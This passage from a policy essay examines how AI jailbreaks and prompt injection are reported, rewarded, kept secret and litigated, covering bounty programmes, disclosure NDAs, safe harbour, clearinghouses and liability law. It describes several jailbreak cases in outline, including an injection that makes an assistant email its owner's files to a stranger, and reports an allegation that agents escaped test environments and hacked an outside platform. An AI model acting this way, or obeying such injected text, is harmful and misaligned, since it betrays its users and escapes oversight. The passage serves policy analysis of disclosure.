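A severity score is useful only if the report reaches someone who will act on it. Suppose a researcher finds a technique that gets a chatbot to answer dozens of questions about making chemical weapons. If the company treats the technique as a security flaw, the researcher can expect an intake form, a reply, and perhaps credit and money, but may get only a feedback button or a general email address if the company treats it as a problem with the model's answers.

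### One finding, two routes

Anthropic set out both routes in the bug bounty rules it posted on HackerOne on 7 May 2026. It promised to acknowledge reports of vulnerabilities in its code and infrastructure within three business days, evaluate them promptly, fix confirmed flaws as far as feasible, and credit finders who wanted to be named. Finders could also report similar flaws to other companies, and Anthropic said it would "never attempt to restrict such disclosures".

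The same rules put jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations out of scope. Anthropic asked people to email these to a separate address with enough detail to replicate the problem, but offered no reward and gave no timetable. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), which covers flaws in its websites and other systems, also excludes jailbreaks and gives a different address for them.

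The chemical weapons technique would therefore have gone to an inbox. xAI has a similar arrangement, and Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply from its inbox.

Calling unwanted compliance a vulnerability has drawbacks too. Anthropic asks finders not to disclose a flaw publicly until it gives written permission, and its rules set no deadline for giving it. By contrast, for flaws Anthropic finds in other people's software, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets a target of sharing details publicly after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, unless there is a compelling security reason to do otherwise.

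The label also affects how much a finding can earn. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that exceptional critical findings now qualify for that amount. OpenAI's separate safety programme pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek. Maximum payouts are a poor guide to typical ones, but a more than twentyfold difference probably affects what skilled people choose to look for.

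### Why a CVE number fits badly

A CVE number gives everyone the same name for a flaw. A hospital's IT department can look up the number, check whether it runs an affected version and install the fix.

Under rules the CVE programme adopted in 2024, the organisations that assign CVE numbers may not reject a flaw solely because the product uses AI or runs in the cloud. The flaw must still be a vulnerability, so the dispute over whether a content rule is a security policy matters here too. A vendor that belongs to the programme normally makes the first decision about flaws in its own products. If it regards jailbreaks as content problems, it can decline to assign a number, although the finder may dispute the decision.

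CVE records usually list which versions of a product have a flaw and which don't. This works badly for a model that runs only on its developer's service, because the developer can change a classifier without changing the model's name. When Anthropic trained a classifier to block the Amazon technique, customers had no update to install and no affected version to look up. A model also fits neither group if a technique that used to work on it often now works less than 1% of the time.

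Still, flaws in hosted services can get CVE numbers. EchoLeak got one even though Microsoft ran the service and fixed the flaw itself. EchoLeak exposed a customer's data, so it was clear what had been violated. That is less clear for a jailbreak, which is probably a bigger obstacle to getting a number than the hosting.

A number would be more useful for a model that people download and run themselves, because a company with its own copy could add a filter once it knew about the weakness. Firms that build products on a hosted model might also want to know that its safeguards had failed, even if only the developer could fix them.

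### The programmes that accept jailbreaks

Paying for jailbreaks is a recent practice. According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), no tech company in August 2024 had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's outputs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave now count only two frontier developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, with any concrete way to report jailbreaks.

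| Programme | What it accepts | Top reward | Who may take part | May finders publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks that beat a set biosafety challenge | $50,000 | Applicants OpenAI accepts | No |
| Anthropic's weapons bounty | Universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics | $25,000 in the May 2025 round | Researchers Anthropic invites | Only with Anthropic's consent |
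| Anthropic's cyber channel | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None | Anyone | Yes, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |

OpenAI pays bounties for prompts that pass a fixed test. Its *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first contestant to find one prompt that made the model answer ten biological and chemical safety questions, starting from a clean chat and without setting off moderation. A team that needed several prompts could win $10,000. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the test to five biology questions and covered the model only in Codex Desktop, a coding application.

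In July OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing private programme for its frontier models from GPT-5.6 onwards and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience. If OpenAI accepts them, they sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

Anthropic ran similar contests while developing its classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes one in which 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. They could win up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, but nobody found one. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced a higher maximum of $25,000 for a newer, unreleased version of the classifiers. When that round ended, Anthropic moved the participants to a new programme for Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports of jailbreaks from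 social media and other public sites, provided they were universal and concerned biological threats.

Under Anthropic's ordinary bounty rules, several vulnerabilities with one underlying cause earn a single reward. Engineers can apply that rule when they can find the cause in the code. With jailbreaks, hundreds of prompts may exploit the same gap in what a model learned, and it is hard to tell which ones do, so the rule would be hard to apply in an open-ended bounty. A company avoids this problem if it uses a fixed test and pays for answers to five set questions.

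The drawback of a bounty is that contestants look for whatever it rewards. In Fable 5's public bounty, people made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, they found no universal jailbreak and only two task-specific ones, on what Anthropic called "simpler, more dual-use tasks". A private bounty drew 2,000 submissions and no jailbreaks, though some outside partners found a handful. Within days of the launch, Amazon's researchers had found the "fix this code" technique. Anthropic considered the technique minor, so the finding doesn't discredit the bounty, but it does show that a company can't use a clean contest result to predict which failures will alarm a government.

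Researchers can also earn money elsewhere, such as in a contest with $300,000 in prizes for tactics that jailbreak leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

### An open channel for cyber jailbreaks

On 30 June 2026, the day the government lifted the export controls on Fable 5, Anthropic announced a HackerOne channel where security researchers can submit potential cyber jailbreaks of the model. Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider the terms unusually open. Anyone can submit without signing an NDA, and finders may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic. They may also report the same jailbreak to other vendors. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to monitor its main jailbreak submission channels around the clock.

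Less than two months earlier, Anthropic's bounty rules had directed all jailbreak reports to an email address. Models had not fundamentally changed in that time, but Anthropic had lost access to its best public model over a reported jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure, rather than the severity of the risk, explains why cyber jailbreaks have an open reporting channel while biological ones remain in a closed programme.

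Pressure surely affected the timing. It may not explain the whole difference, because software defenders can use the details of a cyber jailbreak to look for attacks and repair their programs, while the public can't do much with the details of a biological one. That would justify keeping prompts and answers secret in the biology programme, but not barring researchers from saying they had found something.

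The channel also doesn't cover OpenAI's models, so the universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't qualify. OpenAI's biology bounty doesn't cover hacking, and the remaining option, its public safety bounty, generally excludes jailbreaks.

### OpenAI's third category

The safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March complicates the choice between the two labels because it invites reports of serious misuse and safety problems whether or not they count as security vulnerabilities. OpenAI's safety and security teams both sort submissions and can transfer reports between the two programmes, so a finder who picks the wrong label doesn't have to start again.

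Third-party prompt injection is the first kind of flaw on OpenAI's list. It includes the case of the assistant that emails its owner's files to a stranger, which is the clearest security vulnerability of the four background cases. OpenAI accepts such reports under "safety", while reports that a user can reach data beyond their permissions go to the security bounty. The maximum reward for reporting a stolen file may therefore depend on which programme handles the report.

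OpenAI requires the injection to work at least 50% of the time. This rules out one-off accidents, but it also rules out an attack that works on two victims in five. At that rate, an attacker who sent the email to a thousand people would succeed against about 400 of them.

Jailbreaks that produce rude language or facts anyone can find with a search engine are out of scope, which seems sensible. Someone who finds a serious cyber jailbreak could submit it under OpenAI's exception for harmful flaws with a definite fix, but can't know in advance whether OpenAI will accept it.

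### What the confidentiality agreements forbid

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object most strongly to the NDAs. OpenAI's covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". A contestant who beat the biology challenge could not tell anyone outside the programme that the model had failed, because that would count as a finding. Participants in Anthropic's weapons bounty may not disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's express consent.

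For ordinary vulnerabilities, Anthropic's 2025 disclosure policy asks anyone who finds a flaw affecting several AI services to report it to each company. Under the weapons bounty, by contrast, Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether someone whose jailbreak also works on a rival's model may warn that rival. The jailbreak could enable far more harm than a website flaw, yet its finder has less freedom to tell the other affected companies.

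Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* calls for a process through which developers can tell one another about significant risks and ways to reduce them. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement now lets its members do this. A company that receives a jailbreak can pass it on, but the researcher who reported it can't make the company do so. Outsiders don't know how often companies use the agreement, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish this information.

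Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object that companies grade reports in private. A researcher with a promising jailbreak submits it without seeing the scoring guide and has nobody independent to appeal to. They want developers to publish the guide and let an outside expert review disputed grades. Under their proposal, a company could overrule the expert only if its leadership signed off, and would have to count the decision in its published statistics. Anthropic's draft severity scale partly meets these proposals for cyber jailbreaks, but not for weapons jailbreaks.

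The companies have reasonable arguments for some of the secrecy. A working prompt for eliciting weapons instructions is dangerous until the developer blocks it, and the model's answers may stay dangerous afterwards. Vetting applicants lets a company distinguish invited testers from people who want the instructions. Anthropic says it ran its 2025 contest by invitation so that it could give participants timely feedback. It has also warned, in a passage Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite, that without legitimate and well-paid channels a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market. Paying for jailbreaks is partly a way to outbid black-market buyers.

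None of this requires permanent secrecy. Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks in Barton-Cooper and Gleave's essay why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it. Some capable people apparently won't sign one. One Hacker News user interested in the GPT-5.5 biology contest wrote that signing an NDA in this area was "a lot to ask". If the best attackers stay away, a contest with no winner is weaker evidence that the safeguards work.

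Barton-Cooper and Gleave also complained that programmes often ran for only a month or two. OpenAI's biology bounty had become permanent a few weeks before they published, which weakens at least that part of their case.

### Safe harbour for an excluded finding

Testing a company's systems can get a researcher banned or sued, and computer-misuse laws may apply too. A *safe harbour* is a company's promise not to ban or sue people who test in good faith. In its May 2026 bounty rules, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who follow those rules when they research and disclose vulnerabilities. Anthropic alone decides who qualifies. The promise covers only legal action, so Anthropic could apparently keep it and still close a researcher's account.

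Anthropic's policies protect researchers only if they are looking for potential vulnerabilities, and jailbreaks are excluded from the vulnerabilities the policies cover. The 2025 version excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Yet Anthropic invites people to email it jailbreaks with enough detail to replicate them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that probing a model for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies. A person who accepts Anthropic's invitation may therefore be sending it evidence of their own violation without a clear promise of protection.

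A lawsuit seems unlikely after the company has asked for the report. But a graduate student can't easily afford a lawyer to confirm that, and losing an account could end a research project. The risk also grows when a technique works on several companies' models, because one company's promise doesn't bind the others.

Companies could fix most of this without deciding whether jailbreaks are vulnerabilities. They could promise not to ban or sue anyone who tests safeguards in good faith, reports the result privately and doesn't spread dangerous answers. The promise would have to name jailbreaks, because their exclusion from the ordinary programme leaves testers unsure whether they are protected.

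### When secrecy helps

In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a software flaw tells the vendor and keeps the flaw secret while the vendor prepares a fix, because publishing too early helps attackers. The finder then publishes the details so that users can check that they have installed the fix and other engineers can learn from the mistake.

A weapons jailbreak that the developer can block suits the first part of this arrangement. Publishing the prompt before the fix would give attackers a working tool, while most users could do nothing to protect themselves. Secrecy can remain useful for a while after the fix, because the same technique may still work on another company's model. But someone then has to warn that company, and a strict NDA can stop the person best placed to do so.

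Researchers can usually keep an attack method secret without hiding that the safeguard failed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose NDAs that cover full prompts and harmful outputs but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the company has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. The NDAs would also let researchers notify governments and other affected developers at any time.

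This separation fails when a model complies with a plain request. If a chatbot explains a nerve agent to anyone who asks, reporting this tells people how to get the explanation. A weakness that took no skill to find may therefore need more secrecy before it is fixed than an elaborate jailbreak does.

Secrecy is much harder to defend for a flaw that hurts the model's own users, such as a chatbot's tendency to encourage delusions. Retraining the model might take months, and users would continue to be harmed while the researcher kept quiet. A psychiatrist who knew about the flaw could at least ask patients about it. Transluce's case-by-case approach suits such flaws better than a standard waiting period.

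The security label can therefore do harm if it leads companies to automatically keep problems of this kind secret. The policy label can lead to dangerous information becoming public if a company tells someone who found a weapons jailbreak to use a feedback button and that person, getting no answer, posts the prompt online.

### Pliny's decision

In June 2026, the researcher known as Pliny, who has published many jailbreaks online, claimed to have broken Fable 5, which Anthropic disputed. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that the company examined Pliny's examples and found that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs. Anthropic said the others contained only general information that was already public, and that a wider review of recent usage had found no sign of anyone getting past its safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content.

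In July Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak but withheld it for fear of causing more model bans. The government had already taken Fable 5 away from everyone over a much narrower technique, so Pliny had reason to expect that publishing might get another model banned.

The threat of publication usually pushes a vendor to fix its product. After June, publication could also push a government to remove the product, including from many people who had never misused it. Because the government had treated a jailbreak as a security threat in the most serious sense, a prominent finder became less willing to disclose one.

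If the jailbreak was real, withholding it from the public was probably right, at least until the developer had a chance to respond. But keeping a technique private doesn't make the model safer unless the developer learns of it, and outsiders can't check the claim. In June, Anthropic could at least look at Pliny's examples and explain what it thought was wrong with them.

### A clearinghouse between finders and companies

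Software researchers who don't want to deal with a vendor directly can report flaws to CERT/CC, which has coordinated such reports since 1988. It contacts the affected vendors, helps them arrange fixes and publishes an advisory. By default it publishes 45 days after the initial report, even if no fix exists, so a vendor can't suppress a finding by ignoring it.

In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton, Harvard, Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon released FLARE-AI, a reporting tool that extends this arrangement to AI. Someone whose jailbreak works on four companies' models could make one report instead of following four sets of rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the project is at an early stage and depends on companies choosing to engage with it. A company that ignores its own safety inbox could presumably ignore CERT/CC too, although CERT/CC has a long record of publishing vulnerabilities.

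Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to go further and create an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would work roughly like this:

1. A researcher passes an identity check and submits a jailbreak at any time of year.
2. The clearinghouse grades it against a common standard, with specialists checking whether the dangerous answers are accurate.
3. It notifies every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and sets a limited period for fixing the problem.
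4. When that period ends, it helps the researcher publish, with credit and a reward that the developers pay for.

It would also publish statistics on how many jailbreaks people find in each model, how severe they are and how long developers take to fix them. Those figures could help customers choose between models without giving attackers a prompt.

This would answer most of the complaints about private grading and lasting NDAs, but it would also create new problems. Thieves and intelligence services would badly want the clearinghouse's collection of working jailbreaks for the world's most capable models. The clearinghouse would depend on money from the companies it graded. Its deadline would be less of a threat than CERT/CC's, because it couldn't responsibly publish the full details of a weapons jailbreak that still worked. But it could publish the developer's name, the subject and the number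 of days since the report, which might embarrass the company into acting.

A June 2026 executive order established a US interagency clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, which sounds similar. Anthropic has agreed to take part and to notify officials when it identifies significant jailbreaks. This could alert the government to a dangerous jailbreak quickly, but it wouldn't give outside researchers anyone independent to report to.

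The independent version might not have persuaded Pliny either, because officials would hear about a jailbreak at the same time as the developer. A finder who fears another ban would want to know beforehand what would lead the government to withdraw a model, and how long the developer would have to fix the safeguard first.

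## Who is answerable for the harm

Suppose a man talks a chatbot into explaining how to make a poisonous gas and uses it to injure his neighbour. People who say he "exploited" the model blame him as an attacker, while those who call the model "defective" blame its developer. Those who say the model was "misused" blame the customer, who may be an individual or a *deployer*, a business that builds its own product on somebody else's model.

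All of these descriptions could be true at once. The man exploited a weakness, he broke the usage policy, and the chatbot did something its developer had meant it to refuse. But the man may be in prison with no money, so the neighbour will probably sue the developer. The practical question is how far the man's guilt excuses the developer.

### The user as intruder

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prohibits obtaining information from a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. It also prohibits knowingly sending code or commands that damage a computer. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) warned that testing the security of any working system could break this law, and that attacks on machine-learning systems probably could too. They expected the Supreme Court to read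 the law narrowly in a case it was about to hear.

The court did so in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police officer had looked up a number plate in a police database for money. This broke his department's rules but not the CFAA, because his job gave him access to the database. The court compared access to a gate that is either open or closed, so a bad purpose doesn't turn permitted access into hacking.

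It is unclear whether someone who jailbreaks a chatbot has passed a closed gate. A developer can argue that a classifier is a technical barrier and that the user got around it. The user can reply that they had an account, typed into the ordinary text box and entered no restricted part of the system, since the model wrote the answer on request. The user's argument seems stronger where the only safeguard was refusal training, which doesn't restrict access to anything. The Supreme Court left open whether a contract or policy can serve as a gate, so a breach of the usage policy alone is a weak basis for a hacking claim.

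The CFAA's provision on damage might reach further. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) considers an attack that fools a bank's image-recognition system with an altered picture. Prosecutors could argue that the picture is code and that the bank's financial loss is the damage. Users also transmit prompts to a computer, so a similar argument might apply to jailbreaks. But the CFAA defines damage as harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems, and a typical jailbreak leaves the model working as it did before.

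The CFAA fits prompt injection much better. If a stranger's email makes an assistant send out its owner's files, the stranger has obtained data from an account they had no right to enter. The owner's permission to use the assistant doesn't extend to the stranger.

Fraud law may also apply, because many jailbreaks involve lying to the model. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) points out that researchers who test a model's guardrails may feed it false information. But federal wire fraud requires a scheme to get money or property by deception, and a researcher who poses as somebody's grandchild to get a forbidden answer has probably obtained neither.

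### Two accusations of hacking

Microsoft applied the intruder theory in court in December 2024, when it sued members of a group it calls Storm-2139 in the Eastern District of Virginia. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group altered the company's AI services and resold access with instructions for making nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft stressed that this violated its terms and required deliberate efforts to bypass its safeguards.

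Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* relies on laws including the CFAA, trademark law, and a copyright law that prohibits breaking digital locks. The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website connected to the group. By February 2025 the company had named some of the developers and was preparing to refer the case to prosecutors.

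However, the group got in with stolen keys. The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme* quotes Microsoft as saying that the group used "exposed customer credentials scraped from public sources". Using someone else's credentials is a familiar kind of unauthorised access, whatever the intruder then does with the model. The preliminary orders therefore don't settle whether a paying customer who made the same images from their own account would be a hacker. That customer would have bypassed the same filters, but without stolen credentials Microsoft would lack its clearest evidence of a break-in.

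OpenAI made a similar accusation after The New York Times sued it for copyright infringement, citing cases in which ChatGPT reproduced Times articles almost word for word. In a February 2024 court filing, OpenAI said the newspaper had "paid someone to hack" its products, meaning that the person had used deceptive prompts, in breach of OpenAI's terms, to exploit a bug. The Times answered that it had simply used the product to look for evidence of copying.

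OpenAI wanted the court to see the copied articles as freak results that no ordinary customer would get; it wasn't seeking damages for a break-in. In the same filing, it accused the Times of an attack and admitted a flaw in its own product by saying it was working to fix the bug. In April 2025 the judge let the main copyright claims proceed without having to decide whether anyone had hacked OpenAI.

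### The chatbot as a defective product

Families suing over deaths have mostly used product liability law, under which a company can be liable for a defective design even if no one attacked the product. In the early test case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide.

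In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes her ruling that the app was a product for claims that "arise from defects in the Character A.I. app rather than ideas or expressions". Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) adds that the court looked at how the developer designed the system to interact with users, including its defaults and lack of safeguards. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

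The judge's distinction matters for unwanted compliance because the harmful output is often an idea or information, such as instructions for making a gas, and courts have long hesitated to treat a book as a defective product. A missing or badly built safeguard is much easier to describe as a design defect. The neighbour's lawyer would therefore focus on the classifier that let the instructions through and say as little as possible about their content.

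*Raine v. OpenAI* directly raises the question of the user's own conduct. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that spring, sued OpenAI. In their complaint, they called his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). They argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

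OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. OpenAI also blamed misuse, saying Adam had broken its terms, which require minors to have a parent's consent and forbid users to seek help in harming themselves or to get around safeguards. His parents allege that ChatGPT itself suggested the pretext that got him past its refusals.

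### When misuse is an excuse

In American product law, misuse is usually a defence only when the maker couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. Standing on a chair to change a light bulb, for example, is a misuse that a chair maker can foresee. Likewise, a company that forbids users to bypass its safeguards has plainly foreseen that some will try. OpenAI's terms may therefore help to show that Adam broke a rule, but they may also make it harder to argue that OpenAI couldn't have foreseen it.

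Foresight alone doesn't make a company liable, though. Car makers, for example, know that people speed. California courts also ask whether a design's benefits outweigh its risks, which depends on the drawbacks of a safer design. A chatbot that refused to discuss suicide at all couldn't help people who need to talk about it, just as a very wide safety margin keeps honest biologists from getting help.

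A further difficulty, according to the National Law Review, is that traditional defect analysis looks for a specific fault and a feasible alternative, but often nobody can trace a model's answer to a particular piece of programming. This seems manageable for jailbreaks, because a plaintiff need not find the faulty part of a neural network if a competitor's product withstood the same attack. FAR.AI's leaderboard, which compares the complete services that customers use, is close to the kind of evidence a court would want.

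Companies also argue that product law doesn't apply to them. The National Law Review notes that OpenAI described ChatGPT in court filings as "a software-based service" and not a product. Google argued in May 2026 that chatbots' changing outputs are unsuitable targets for claims under product law, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Juries have been willing to blame other software companies. Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports that state court juries in New Mexico and California returned verdicts in March against social media companies for harm to minors.

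A court may also have to decide what users agreed to. In a San Jose lawsuit over xAI's chatbot Grok, the plaintiffs dispute which version of the company's terms binds them. KQED reports that one plaintiff opened an account in March 2009, when the terms had no clause binding users to future revisions. Even a clear contract with the man who made the gas would not bind his neighbour, who never signed it.

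No verdict in *Raine* has settled these arguments. In February, a court order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), grouped the case with other suits for joint handling in California. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen suits in July and that lawyers expected at least 50. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported that on 1 December the families were still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

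### Europe's new rules

European law will soon settle some of these questions. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A model released before then would seem to fall under the older rules, though it isn't obvious how courts will treat one that its developer keeps changing under the same name.

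If the neighbour lived in the EU and the chatbot came out after that date, a claim against its developer would go roughly like this:

1. **Is the chatbot a product?** Article 4 includes software, and the directive's recitals (its explanatory preamble) extend this to software that people use over the internet. Calling ChatGPT a service would therefore help OpenAI less than it might in California. Article 2 excludes free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity.
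2. **Does the injury count?** Article 6 covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to private property and data. Money lost to a swindler who used a chatbot probably wouldn't qualify.
3. **Was the chatbot defective?** Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable use and any safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements.
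4. **Can the neighbour prove it?** Normally the neighbour must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But Article 9 can force the developer to hand over relevant evidence, and if it doesn't, Article 10 tells the court to presume a defect. The court can also presume one when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely.
5. **Does the man's crime reduce what the developer owes?** Under Article 13, it doesn't. If a defect and a third party's act together caused the damage, the developer remains liable for all of it.

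The neighbour would find the defect hardest to prove. Most people would expect a commercial chatbot to refuse to explain a chemical weapon, especially when its developer has advertised its safeguards. Fewer would agree on whether it should refuse a request like "fix this code". A developer can also argue that a product isn't defective merely because a better one came out later, so a new classifier doesn't by itself prove that the old one was inadequate.

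The recitals create another obstacle by excluding information from the definition of a product. European courts will probably face the same argument as the judge in *Garcia* did over whether the harm came from the chatbot's design or its words.

The recitals give an example involving a third party, in which somebody exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability that made a product less safe than the public may expect. In such a case, a company gains little by saying that an attacker "exploited" its model, because the claimant can agree and add that the exploitable weakness was the defect.

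OpenAI's defence in *Raine* would be different under these rules. A stranger's conduct cannot count against a claim, but Article 13 lets a court reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person was also at fault. OpenAI could therefore still argue that a user had behaved unreasonably. Article 15 prevents a company from excluding its liability by contract, so OpenAI couldn't rely on a clause in which the user gave up the right to compensation.

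Deployers can also be liable. A pharmacy that sells a health assistant under its own name counts as the manufacturer, and the model's developer can be liable as the maker of a defective component. The injured person can claim the full amount from either, leaving the two companies to settle how much each owes. A company that substantially modifies a model outside the developer's control, for instance by training it to stop refusing requests, is liable as a manufacturer when it puts the modified model on the market.

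### When a report becomes evidence

If a company logs a jailbreak report and somebody later gets hurt, the log is evidence that the company knew its safeguard could fail. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a 2024 warning from legal scholars that keeping such a record "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence", and suggest that this gives companies a perverse reason not to acknowledge reports.

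They don't show that any company has ignored a report for this reason, and outsiders couldn't distinguish deliberate silence from an understaffed inbox. Silence also seems to offer little legal advantage, because the finder keeps a copy of the report and even an automated reply proves that it arrived. A jury would probably think worse of a company that received evidence of a chemical weapons jailbreak and did nothing than of one that investigated and failed to fix it. A cautious lawyer would be more tempted to recommend having no inbox at all.

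How much that helps depends on the legal claim. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) describes a case over two deaths in which a claim of failure to warn depends on the risks known to the defendant. But California's strict liability rules also cover risks that a maker could have known about from the best available science, so ignorance isn't a complete defence. The EU directive excuses a manufacturer only if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, so a manufacturer can't defend itself by saying it hadn't read reports of the defect.

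In US federal courts, a plaintiff generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the product was defective, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make repairs. This rule protects a patch but not the report that prompted it. Lawmakers could give similar protection to a company's record of receiving and investigating reports in good faith, but injured people would then lose some of their best evidence.

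A bill in Illinois, SB 3444, would go much further by limiting liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI. OpenAI testified for it in April 2026 but retreated from its support after a public backlash. Anthropic lobbied against it from the start, and a spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", as Barton-Cooper and Gleave report. Such a limit might make companies less afraid of reports, but it would also give them less reason to act on them. Protection would do more good if companies received it only when they ran a working reporting channel and fixed the problems reported.

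By contrast, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). That would fit cases such as an assistant sending its owner's files to a stranger or an agent attacking someone else's computer. It is less clear whether the act would cover the poisonous gas case, because the model only answered a question and the man took the action.

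Agents can also cause harm without any attacker or careless customer. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (November 2026), filed with three other groups against five AI companies, alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in July and hacked an outside platform. If that is right, OpenAI can't say that someone exploited or misused its model, since nobody asked for the attack.

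### What courts ask instead

So far, American judges have mostly ruled without deciding whether unwanted compliance is a security flaw. In *Garcia*, the court asked whether the harm came from the app's design. In April 2026, a woman told a San Francisco court that ChatGPT had fuelled her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her and that he was using it to harass her. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order did not require anyone to classify the chatbot's behaviour, because OpenAI could help protect her simply by keeping him out of his account.

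A more common dispute is over what a company could have foreseen. A woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which she says ChatGPT encouraged. OpenAI replies that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This argument is stronger than the one about terms of use in *Raine*, because a developer can easily foresee that some users will ask for help with violence but will find it much harder to tell which of them will act, unless the conversation makes that plain.

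State governments have found a way to sue that depends less on any single answer. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly alleging that it made unfounded claims about safety. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the complaints also call some guardrails easy to circumvent. A jailbreak would then be evidence that the company's advertising was false, and it wouldn't matter much whether engineers called it a vulnerability.

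A court has applied existing law even to a chatbot's false statements. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck pursue a defamation claim over Google's former chatbot Bard, while acknowledging "a new frontier for defamation law" (Claims Journal, 2026).

The security label matters where a law makes security part of the test. A CFAA claim for unauthorised access requires proof that the access was unauthorised, and European courts must consider relevant cybersecurity requirements when they decide whether a product is defective. Elsewhere, liability depends mostly on foreseeability and causation, along with reasonable care in negligence cases and the safety people may expect in product cases. These are mostly early rulings, and appeal courts could still overturn them.

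The way a developer classifies a jailbreak report can still be used as evidence against it. A developer that rated the jailbreak critical would struggle to persuade a jury that it couldn't have foreseen the harm. If it had instead dismissed the report as a content complaint, it would have to explain why it treated a chemical weapon as no more urgent than offensive language.

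## How regulators classify it

American judges have mostly avoided classifying unwanted compliance, but legislators and regulators have had to write definitions, and these conflict. The EU's main AI law lists some attacks on models under cybersecurity, while its accompanying code of practice puts jailbreaking under safety. In California, the theft of a model can count as a "safety" incident. These labels partly determine whether a company that learns of a working jailbreak must tell a government, and how soon.

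### Two labels in Europe's AI Act

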